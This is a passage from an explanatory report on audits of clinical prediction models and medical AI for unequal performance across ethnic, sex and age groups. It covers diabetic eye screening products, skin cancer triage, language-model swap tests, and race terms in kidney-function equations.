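| White | 3.7 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| Mixed or other | 2.6 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| South Asian | 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Black | 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.7 |

The researchers called the adjustment minor, but it removed most of the predicted advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors for Black patients. Without it, the model would have predicted that these drugs lowered their blood sugar by about 3.6 mmol/mol more than DPP-4 inhibitors, instead of 0.6. The published interval for Black patients is also probably missing a minus sign, because the other three intervals are symmetrical and a symmetrical interval around 0.6 would run from −0.5 to 1.7. If so, the data do not establish that SGLT2 inhibitors lower blood sugar more than DPP-4 inhibitors in Black patients.

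After correction, the predicted differences between the drugs were well calibrated in all four groups, and the researchers recommend recalibrating the model before using it in a new population. SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart and kidneys as well as lowering blood sugar, so a small difference in HbA1c would not by itself justify giving Black patients the other drug.

### Mental health crises, hospital stays and disability

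*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust. Each week it estimates a patient's risk of a crisis, such as an emergency assessment or hospital admission, in the next 28 days. The data came from 17,122 patients who had already had at least two crises. About 66% were White, 15% Asian and 9% Black.

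The model's AUROC was 0.797 overall (95% interval 0.793 to 0.802). It was 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients, at roughly 0.74 compared with 0.80. The researchers also checked gender, disability and age, and reported a notable difference only for age, with an AUROC of 0.743 for under-18s and 0.840 for people aged 65 to 74. They chose not to investigate the causes of the ethnic gap because there were too many known and unknown biases they could not control for.

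In the same study, the model ranked patients much worse, with an AUROC of 0.617, when the trust had recorded nothing about them for a year or more. If Black patients' records had longer gaps, that could explain part of the difference, and comparing Black and White patients with equally recent records would show how much. The outcome label could also matter. Black people in England are detained under the Mental Health Act more than three times as often as White people, so a recorded crisis may not mean quite the same thing in the two groups.

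The trust then tried the model for six months. Every two weeks, four community teams received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores, and clinicians rated the predictions useful in 64% of cases. Ranking errors matter with a list this short, because a patient ranked too low does not appear on it. Nobody could tell whether the model prevented crises, because ignoring its predictions to find out would have been unethical.

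Garriga and colleagues' check on disability is rare among the UK audits described here. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a model built only for people with a learning disability, using Welsh records of 62,243 admissions of 9,618 adults. The model predicts on the first day whether a hospital stay will last at least four days. Its results were almost identical for men and women, with AUROCs of 0.759 and 0.756 respectively, and it missed 22.4% of men's long stays and 22.9% of women's.

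Ethnicity was harder to examine because about a quarter of the patients had no recorded ethnicity, and the Black, Asian, Mixed and Other groups each made up less than 3%, or fewer than 150 men and fewer than 150 women. Among Black women, 65.9% of admissions lasted four days or more, compared with 30.4% among women in the "Other" group. The groups were so small that a few people with repeated admissions could account for much of that difference. The researchers found unequal errors between ethnic groups and tried two methods of reducing them. Because everyone in the study had a learning disability, it cannot show whether a general length-of-stay model works as well for people with a learning disability as for everyone else.

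The NHS uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) to identify hospital patients who are deteriorating. It adds up points for vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, a 2025 research plan, proposes to refine the score using one NHS trust's records and to add age and ethnicity. NEWS2 relies on pulse oximeters, so any audit of it should also compare patients by skin tone.

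### Audits in other health services

A risk score's sensitivity at a given threshold can differ widely between women and men. CHARGE-AF, an American score, estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested it on three datasets, the largest with 4.75 million US patients. Among people aged 65 to 74 in that dataset, its sensitivity at a 5% threshold was 31 percentage points lower for women than for men (95% interval 30 to 32).

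CHARGE-AF does not include sex, but it uses height and weight, which are lower on average in women and so reduce their scores. Its AUROC was higher in women than in men, so an auditor who compared only AUROC would have concluded that the score favoured women. Race is an input, and being White raises the score. At ages 75 to 84, sensitivity was 17 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. The gaps by sex and race were smaller in UK Biobank, perhaps because its participants were all under 75.

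Calibration results can also mislead. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit at the University of California, Davis, of a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. At the same predicted risk, African American and Hispanic patients had more admissions than white patients. The model overestimated everyone's risk because the developers had trained it on equal numbers of people who had and had not been to hospital. The extra admissions therefore brought the two groups closer to their predictions, which the researchers described as slightly better calibration. But if a hospital offers help to the patients with the highest scores, an African American patient needs a higher real risk than a white patient to get the same score. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied put Black patients at the same kind of disadvantage.

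Some audits report no difference between groups. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* found no significant link between a sepsis model's predictions and race, ethnicity or gender after allowing for whether patients had sepsis. This is reassuring only if the study had enough sepsis cases in each group to detect a difference large enough to matter.

*Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (2026) reports that, with one method of filling in missing data, flagging the 1% of people at highest risk found 33% of cancers in Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 24% in White patients. The 33% is 7 cancers out of 21, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 17% and 55%. A different method of filling in missing data cut sensitivity, the share of cancers found, from 25% to 14% in Black patients and from 24% to 13% in White patients, a larger difference than the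 gap between those two groups. Calibration was worst for Black patients, even though the model ranked them by risk more accurately than it ranked White patients.

*Evaluation of machine learning models for early prediction of gestational diabetes* found larger differences in how well models ranked women by their risk of diabetes in pregnancy. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Caucasian women, 0.77 for black African women and 0.76 for Asian women. The significance tests treated each combination of model and dataset as a separate result. Many models tested on the same women do not provide much more evidence than one, so the p-values (below 0.001) exaggerate how certain the gaps are.

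### What recurs

| Model | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| SPARRA | AUROC | 0.76 at 65 and over, 0.71 at 25 and under |
| Mental health crisis model | AUROC | About 0.80 for White patients, 0.74 for Black patients |
| Gestational diabetes models | AUROC | 0.84 for Caucasian women, 0.76 for Asian women |
| CHARGE-AF | Sensitivity | 31 points lower for women than men at 65 to 74 |
| Diabetes drug model | Error in predicted fall in HbA1c | 1.6 mmol/mol for White patients, 3.0 for Black patients |
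| QRISK3 in chest pain patients | Share of events predicted | 53% in men, 48% in women |

Ranking ability usually differs by only 0.01 or 0.02 between men and women. It differs more by ethnicity, by up to about 0.08 in these studies, and often most by age. CHARGE-AF's ranking ability fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at 85 to 90. Part of the age difference is unavoidable because people of similar age are harder to tell apart, but the score is still of little use for a hospital's oldest patients.

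Sensitivity and false positive rates at a threshold vary the most between groups. For well-calibrated scores, this is largely because the disease is more common in some groups than in others. Calibration was fairly even across groups in SPARRA and the Q scores, whose developers used very large sets of British records and took account of deprivation. It was less even when researchers applied a model to new patients, as with the diabetes drug model and QRISK3 in people with chest pain. A hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere should therefore check its calibration by group first.

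Researchers often could not interpret the ethnic gaps they found. Thoma and colleagues had too much missing data, Garriga and colleagues did not investigate the causes, and Crowley and colleagues had too few Black children in their test data. Pooling ethnic groups makes gaps even harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence methods to detect heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, a UK study, tested its model on all non-White patients as one group. Researchers can sometimes avoid pooling. In *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning*, Allery, Pineda Moncusi and colleagues used national records of 2.5 million people with COVID-19 to develop separate heart-risk models for 19 ethnic groups.

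Published audits also don't cover a representative sample of the models in use. Outsiders can most easily audit scores with published formulas, such as QRISK3 and CHARGE-AF. Other audits come from people with a stake in the model. The SPARRA team included Public Health Scotland staff, and the mental health team tested its own product. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that prominent papers on new models rarely discuss fairness.

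The selection of models for audit could bias the picture either way, because researchers may choose models they suspect of being unfair, while companies have little reason to publish bad results. Hospitals can also use a poor model for years without noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of patient-record systems, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out the overall miss rate from their own experience, let alone the rate for each ethnic group.

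## What audits of AI that reads images and clinical notes have found

AI that reads an image estimates whether disease is present now, so an auditor can compare its answer with an expert's reading of the same image, whereas an auditor of a ten-year heart-risk score has to wait years to find out who had a heart attack. The expert's reading is a judgement, though, and can be biased like any other outcome label.

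Image files seldom record the patient's ethnicity, so auditors have to link each image to a patient record, which may contain errors. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could identify a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do, so leaving ethnicity out of the data does not prevent a model from detecting it. Auditors also need the company's cooperation to test a commercial scan reader.

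### Eight products for diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. The NHS regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and up to three trained graders examine the images. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested AI products that would screen the images first, so that human graders saw only those the AI flagged. A false alarm would take up some of a grader's time, while a missed case would probably go unnoticed until the next screening, one or two years later.

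The NHS and two charities funded the researchers, who came from universities and NHS trusts. They invited 25 companies, and eight took part. Each installed its software on a secure server, where the software processed 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. No company had trained its product on these images, and none saw the human grades. Of the patients screened, 32% were White, 17% Black and 39% South Asian. The researchers chose the size of the study in advance so that results for the rarest and most serious form of the disease would be about equally precise in all three groups.

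The table shows each product's sensitivity for "referable" disease, meaning disease serious enough to need further assessment under the programme's rules. It excludes images the graders could not read. The last column gives the share of people without referable disease whom the product flagged.

| Product | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 and over | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
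| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 85.2% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 88.9% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 82.2% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% | 13.5% |
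| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 81.9% | 24.6% |

Every product found more than 95% of cases of moderate-to-severe disease and of the most advanced stage. Each product's sensitivity for these cases usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, but by up to 7 points in the oldest patients. Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic differences by ethnicity, sex or deprivation, and concluded that performance was equitable.

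That conclusion holds for severe disease but not for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi missed 16% of cases in Black patients and 9% in White patients, and Retmarker missed 20% and 12%. The groups were large enough to rule out chance. About three-quarters of the referable cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the macula, the centre of the retina, and these cases accounted for most of the variation. The harm from missing them is probably small. Among 18,887 cases of referable disease in people with good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent referral.

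The false positive rates suggest that the gaps have different causes. DRISTi wrongly flagged 54% of White patients without referable disease but 38% of Black patients, so it flags White patients more readily whether or not they are ill. A lower threshold for Black patients might close much of that gap. Remidio found slightly fewer of the cases in Black patients than in White patients, but it wrongly flagged 22% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 17% of White patients. It seems to separate ill from healthy people less well in Black patients, and changing the threshold would not correct that. Some of these differences could also arise because the mix of mild and severe disease varies between groups.

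The screening programme requires human graders to have a sensitivity above 85%. MONA and Retmarker would fail that standard overall. DRISTi would pass overall, at 87.2%, but fail for Black patients and for people under 30. Remidio would fail for people aged 75 and over. Only NEC, EyeArt, EyeCheckup and OphtAI would pass in every ethnic and age group, and NEC would do so by flagging most of the people it screened.

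Age made more difference than ethnicity for several products, particularly when the researchers counted unreadable images as cases, since those patients also need follow-up. By that measure, MONA flagged only 59% of the people aged 75 and over who needed attention. Cataracts and small pupils make older eyes harder to photograph, and human graders also struggle with these images. In records from two London programmes, the first grader identified 99% of cases of active advanced disease in people under 30 and 92% in people aged 75 and over.

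The study compared the products' results with human grades, but graders disagree fairly often about mild disease, and they could see patients' demographic details while grading. A second grader checked only 10% of the images in which the first had found nothing, so when a product spotted a case the first grader had missed, it would usually have been counted as a false positive. Companies also chose whether to take part. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that some of the other 17 stayed away for fear of poor results, so the eight that took part may be better than the market as a whole.

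### Skin cancer triage

There is much less evidence on skin cancer AI for the patients about whom there is most concern. The NHS uses DERM, made by Skin Analytics, to sort urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the mole or mark with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM classes it as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph.

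NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) gives DERM a sensitivity for cancer of 97%, based on the company's own data from NHS services. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome usable in the calculation. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole they think is harmless, so a cancer that DERM wrongly clears may be found only if the patient returns.

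Very few of the patients studied had dark skin. Of two clinical studies that NICE considered, one reported that 0% of participants had black skin and the other 1%. The paper on the first study, *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, reports that 2.2% of participants had skin types IV to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). None of the participants with types V or VI had skin cancer, so the study could not measure sensitivity for those skin types.

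The main reason is that skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin. Stakeholders told NICE that fewer than 0.5% of UK diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. In those groups, a larger share of suspicious marks are on the palms and soles, where DERM cannot be used. Patients with marks there usually go straight to a dermatologist, so any figure for DERM's accuracy on dark skin leaves out some of the most dangerous cases.

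Skin Analytics reports that, since 2020, DERM has correctly identified every case of melanoma and the two other main skin cancers that it has assessed in patients with skin types V and VI. This is less reassuring if there were few cancers. The true sensitivity could still be as low as 69% if there were 10, or 88% if there were 30.

A government-commissioned evaluation at four NHS sites also found similar sensitivity across skin types. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary from a regional research body, calls this analysis exploratory and recommends repeating it with more data. Dermatologists at these sites gave a "second read" to every case that DERM had classed as low risk. They overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges and found seven cancers among them, mostly low-risk ones.

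Because of the lack of evidence, NICE and NHS England both called for a health professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin. NICE made this a condition of allowing the NHS to use DERM for three years while researchers gather data. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends this second read throughout the three years, but says hospitals may drop it for other patients once they are confident in the system. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, which used the company's monitoring data from two NHS hospitals, had argued that the evidence already supported removing the second read for low-risk lesions.

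The second read is a sensible precaution, but its accuracy depends on the reader. Skin Analytics told NICE that health professionals are also less accurate when they assess skin lesions in Black and Asian patients. A clinic also has to decide whose skin counts as black or brown. NICE's clinical experts advised researchers to measure skin tone with an instrument instead of the Fitzpatrick scale.

The NHS is expanding its use of DERM, Skin Analytics' AI tool for skin cancer checks, before better evidence is available. In October 2026 the company announced a roll-out across the South East region of NHS England (Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026)). A study meant to provide that evidence is still in preparation. According to Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*, NHS England commissioned the study, which will cover at least 200,000 adults, half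 of them in services that use DERM, and NHS and university researchers will analyse the data independently of the company.

Even 100,000 patients may be too few. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so that group would include about 6,000 cancers. If 0.5% of those were in Black and Asian patients, there would be 30. The researchers could raise that number by choosing hospitals in diverse cities. They also plan to use existing NHS records, so the comparison by skin tone will depend on whatever each clinic recorded.

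### Chest X-rays and breast screening

The best-known early warning about imaging AI came from a 2021 study by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who trained models on large American collections of chest X-rays. The models wrongly labelled images as free of disease more often when the patient was female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Because the researchers built the models themselves, the study shows what can happen when a developer uses such data, but not that any commercial product has the same fault.

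In 2022 Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker pointed out that different disease rates and labelling errors could produce similar gaps. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that developers could correct a model's gaps on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but that the correction often failed on images from elsewhere. A supplier's evidence that a model is fair at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that it will be fair at another.

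In 2024, Derek Nguyen and colleagues at Duke University tested a commercial breast-screening AI product on the scans of 4,855 American women who did not have cancer. Compared with White women, the odds of a false alarm were about 1.5 times as high for Black women and lower for Asian women. Because none of the women had cancer, the study could not show whether the product missed more cancers in one group. In February 2025, the UK government announced EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women. NHS screening finds roughly 8 or 9 cancers per 1,000 women, so the trial would include about 6,000 cancers. A group making up 3% of the women would have about 180, roughly enough to detect a ten-percentage-point gap in sensitivity if AI read every scan.

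### Swapping one word in a care record

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now summarise long care records. A summary has no single correct answer, so an auditor cannot calculate its sensitivity. The usual alternative is a swap test, also called a counterfactual test:

1. Take a real record and write a second version that differs only in the characteristic under test, so that "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith".
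2. Check that nothing else has changed.
3. Give both versions to the model.
4. Repeat this many times, because a language model can produce different text each time from the same input.
5. Compare the two sets of results across all the records.

Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, applied the method to social care in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He started with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, taken from one London council's records. He removed records that described domestic violence and records that would make no sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to write a version of each description with the person's sex swapped, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length. This left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised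 each version at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma, a Google model also released in 2024, showed many. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications. Overall, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men and 8% more about mental health. Rickman checked whether the models had invented the men's illnesses and found only 18 invented medical terms in all the summaries, so Gemma had mostly left out true details about the women.

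Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could lead to her getting less help. Rickman did not test this, and a social worker who visits her may notice what the summary omitted. Llama 3 may have had an advantage in the test because it also wrote the swapped texts. Both models are small and old by current standards, but they behaved very differently despite being similar in size and age, so a council or hospital cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

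In a 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it. That proportion is probably inflated, because researchers are less likely to publish tests that find no bias.

### What a swap test cannot detect

The swap test takes little effort and needs neither a recorded outcome nor accurate ethnicity data, since the auditor assigns the characteristic. But it detects only one kind of unfairness, in which the stated characteristic itself changes the model's output.

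An audit that changes only a patient's stated ethnicity and compares the model's outputs can miss bias already in the notes. If social workers write shorter, vaguer notes about Bangladeshi patients because they did not use an interpreter, a model will summarise those notes poorly, and it will do equally poorly after the auditor changes "Bangladeshi" to "White British". The test would also miss a model's poor understanding of a condition that mainly affects one group. Wording that hints at a patient's background, such as a street name or a place of worship, usually remains after the change.

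Discarding records that cannot be swapped excludes the cases in which sex matters most, such as gynaecological illness. Where sex matters medically, a difference in the model's output between the two versions may be correct. An auditor also cannot tell from the test which output is right. If a model recommends a scan for the man but not the woman, it may be under-testing her or over-testing him.

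An auditor also needs an unbiased way to compare the results. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a text is, and discarded one because it scored the original records differently from their gender-swapped copies even before they were summarised. Averages can hide serious individual errors. BART, an older model, called women's decisions "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times. These were too few cases for statistical significance, but a single such remark could change how a social worker treats a client.

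### Teams of models in the emergency department

Some developers now have several language models discuss a case before answering, hoping that the group will correct its members' mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, university researchers Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used a swap test to find out whether discussion removes bias. They took 120 real cases from a US emergency department and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and the study covered five models and four patterns of communication. The copies gave separate answers, debated for two rounds and then committed to a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

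Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered the urgency level in 6% to 11% of readings, depending on the model. In about 80% of those, the Black patient got the more urgent level. Final decisions still tended to give Black patients the more urgent level in all 20 combinations of model and communication pattern. The average gap was small, at 0.044 of a level, equivalent to moving about 16 in 360 patients up by one level.

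Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model had some communication pattern that amplified its bias. Their figures support this less well than the main finding. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. Before discussion, when the communication pattern could not yet have had any effect, Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four patterns, so differences of that size can arise by chance. The 20 combinations also share the same 120 cases, so they are not 20 separate confirmations. The evidence does show that discussion did not remove the bias.

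Wang and colleagues argue that giving Black patients more urgent care diverts limited emergency care on the basis of a label and exposes patients to unnecessary tests, though it might look harmless or even like a correction of past neglect. The swap test cannot show whether the Black or the White version received the better decision. The models were also poor at triage, matching the level in the hospital's records in only 35% to 44% of cases, and the researchers do not present them as ready for hospital use.

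The most useful result for auditors is that other checks would have missed the bias. Accuracy was almost the same for the Black and White versions, so an audit that compared only error rates would have passed every team. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. Wang and colleagues reran the test with two of the models and examined 1,983 written rationales from cases in which the race label had changed the decision, and none mentioned race. Removing every mention of race just before the final decision made no real difference, because the bias was already in the triage levels and test orders the models had passed on. Removing those mentions before the first model received the case necessarily eliminated the gap and kept accuracy similar, but real notes contain other clues to a patient's race.

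## What can be done about a gap between groups

An auditor who has confirmed a gap needs to know its cause before choosing a remedy, because a remedy that narrows a gap with one cause can widen a gap with another. Adding ethnicity to a model can correct a score that underestimates a group's risk, but it can also make the model reproduce the decisions of doctors who admit that group to hospital too rarely. Many remedies also affect the group the model already served well.

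| Remedy | Effect on the badly served group | Effect on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcome label | Gains if the old label hid its illness | Loses places if places are limited |
| More data | Gains if the model had seen too few of its members | Usually little change |
| Recalibration by group | Scores match its real risk, so the model flags more or fewer of its members | None |
| Ethnicity as an input | Much the same as recalibration | Scores may shift slightly the other way |
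| Separate models | Gains if different factors predict its illness | Little change if the group is large |
| Lower threshold for one group | Fewer missed cases, more false alarms | None, unless places are limited |
| Restricting the model's use | Care partly returns to what it was without the model | None |
| Withdrawing the model | Loses whatever benefit it had | Loses whatever benefit it had |

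### Better labels, more data and recalibration

When the recorded outcome understates one group's illness, training the model to predict a better measure of illness removes the cause of the gap. In the American hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost moved about 13 of every 100 places at the top of the ranking from White to Black patients. The hospital would then help sicker people on the same budget, but some White patients who previously qualified would not get a place.

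More data helps when a model was trained on too few patients from a group to learn how the disease looks in them. It does not correct errors that the new records share with the old ones, such as oximeter readings that are too high on dark skin.

Recalibration by group needs no new model, only enough patients with the outcome in each group, but it can take care away from the group it was meant to help. In the two-group example used earlier to explain the measures, the model gave flagged patients in group B a risk of 41% when their real risk was 31%. At a 40% threshold the clinic would flag 260 patients in group B, 80 of whom were ill. After recalibration nobody in group B reaches the threshold, so sensitivity falls from 80% to zero in that group and stays at 80% in group A. By the clinic's own weighing of harms this is an improvement, since net benefit in group B rises from −0.04 to 0, but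 an auditor who compared only sensitivity would conclude that recalibration had seriously harmed group B.

To apply the right correction, the clinic has to know each patient's ethnic group. Recalibrating by ethnicity therefore uses ethnicity as an input, and the objections to doing so still apply.

### The dispute over ethnicity as an input

People from different ethnic groups can have the same blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history but different risks of a heart attack. A model that leaves out ethnicity may give them the same score. *Diversity and Representation in Cardiovascular Research* reports that the American Framingham score, which does not use ethnicity, generally underestimates risk in South Asian people and more often overestimates it in African and East Asian people.

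QRISK3 includes ethnicity for this reason. Its published formula multiplies a man's rate of heart disease and stroke by about 1.7 if he is Bangladeshi and about 0.7 if he is Black Caribbean, compared with an otherwise identical white man. A man who would score 8% if he were white scores about 13% if he is Bangladeshi, which puts him above the 10% threshold for statins. A man who would score 12% if he were white scores about 9% if he is Black Caribbean, which puts him below it.

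Critics object that including ethnicity in a risk score can make a social disadvantage look biological. If a group is ill more often because of poverty or poor care, a fixed adjustment for that group makes the difference seem unavoidable. The categories are also crude, and NHS records often have them wrong, so a receptionist's guess at a patient's ethnicity can change the patient's score. Defenders reply that the adjustment describes average risk whatever its cause, and that a man whose risk is high because he is poor needs a statin as much as anyone else at the same risk.

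Sometimes other inputs make a race term unnecessary. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* describes an American model for people with type 2 diabetes that was more accurate and fairer across racial groups than a standard heart-risk tool. It kept that advantage when trained without race, and signs of kidney disease were among its most important inputs.

### The race term in kidney-function equations

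The best-known dispute over such a term concerns estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the usual measure of kidney function. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product mainly from muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. American studies found that Black participants had, on average, more creatinine than white participants at the same true kidney function. The CKD-EPI 2009 equation therefore multiplied a Black patient's result by about 1.16. This brought the estimates closer to measured function in those studies, but it made a Black patient look healthier than a white patient with the same blood test result. The multiplier raised a result of 18 to 21, and American patients not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below.

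The UK adopted the ethnicity adjustment from the American research, and NICE removed it in August 2021. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the NICE committee noted that nobody had done the studies in UK populations and that the adjustment took no account of people of mixed ethnicity. In the UK Kidney Association's *The rationale for removing adjustment for ethnicity from eGFRcreatinine*, kidney organisations added that laboratories applied the adjustment inconsistently and that looking at a patient's muscle mass would be more reliable. They admitted that without the adjustment, some muscular Black patients could be wrongly diagnosed with kidney disease and lose access to some drugs.

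The largest British test came five years later. *Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups* (Gama, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,879 patients whose kidney function hospitals had also measured directly. The table gives the average error, in mL/min/1.73 m², of four equations without a race term. A positive figure means that the equation overestimates kidney function.

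| Equation | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009, race term removed | +10.1 | +4.5 | +14.8 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, the American replacement | +13.4 | +7.9 | +17.7 |
| European Kidney Function Consortium | +5.2 | +0.6 | +9.9 |
| Revised Lund-Malmö | +1.5 | −2.6 | +5.7 |

Putting the American 16% adjustment back into the 2009 equation would raise its average error in Black patients from 4.5 to about 17, so the UK was right to drop it. The UK Kidney Association had written that no study showed higher creatinine production in Black people in the UK. But in these data, Black patients had a median creatinine of 81 micromoles per litre and White patients 75, at similar measured kidney function. The difference looks about half as large as the adjustment assumed, and the equation's general overestimate of kidney function more than cancels it.

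South Asian patients, for whom the old equation never had a term, had the largest errors. Such errors can make patients miss out on treatment. Doctors can start dapagliflozin, which protects the kidneys, at an eGFR between 25 and 75. Of the 6,586 patients whose measured function was in that range, the 2021 equation put 52% above 75 and the Lund-Malmö equation put 29% above it. The problem was worse among South Asian patients. Changing the equation helped every group far more than restoring the race term could have. However, most patients in the study came from cancer and blood clinics, where illness and muscle loss raise estimates. Errors were smaller in patients referred by kidney specialists.

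The UK Kidney Association's *UKKA Patient Safety Alert* (2023) told laboratories to keep the 2009 equation without the term and not to adopt the 2021 one until researchers had tested it in the UK. The 2021 equation seems to have come into use anyway. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease*, a smaller British study, describes it as widely adopted, and found that it underestimated kidney function in Black participants by 7.6 and overestimated it in South Asian participants by 7.5. The two studies found errors in opposite directions for Black patients, but in both, the largest overestimate was in South Asian patients.

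### Repairing the damage in the United States

The US went further than the UK by trying to compensate patients. According to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant patients, the transplant network banned race-based eGFR equations in July 2022. Since January 2023, transplant programmes have had to look for Black candidates whose eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it, and backdate their waiting time.

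Between then and June 2025, 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected, according to HealthDay. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the average gain was 1.7 years and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). However, the overall rate was rising at the time, which may have hidden some loss of transplants among them, since each kidney can go to only one person.

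The policy helped only some of those affected. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney. The policy also relies on old test results, so it cannot help patients whose doctors never tested or referred them because an earlier estimate looked reassuring.

American health systems are also removing race adjustments from other clinical tools. Twelve in the Philadelphia area agreed to drop them from four tools, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties doing the same.

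### What deleting the field does

Models can detect a patient's recorded ethnicity from vital signs as well as from X-rays, so removing the ethnicity field does not guarantee that they ignore it. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used the records of 844 Black and 844 White patients in US intensive care, matched by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, to train models to tell the two groups apart from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.74.

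Most of the signal came from pulse oximeters. Without blood pressure, models reached 0.72 with oximeter readings but only 0.60 with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood. The signal is too weak to identify an individual reliably but strong enough to shift a group's average score. Deleting the field can even do harm here, because a developer can't correct for misleading readings without knowing which patients have them.

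The race field can still make a large difference. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used 376,211 visits to one Boston emergency department to train and test two versions of a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted.

| Measure | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.838 | 0.839 |
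| Sensitivity, White patients | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity, Black patients | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Sensitivity, Hispanic patients | 48.9% | 38.9% |

An auditor who looked only at AUROC would have seen no reason to consider race. But the sensitivity gap between White and Black patients was 11 points without race in the model and 22 points with it.

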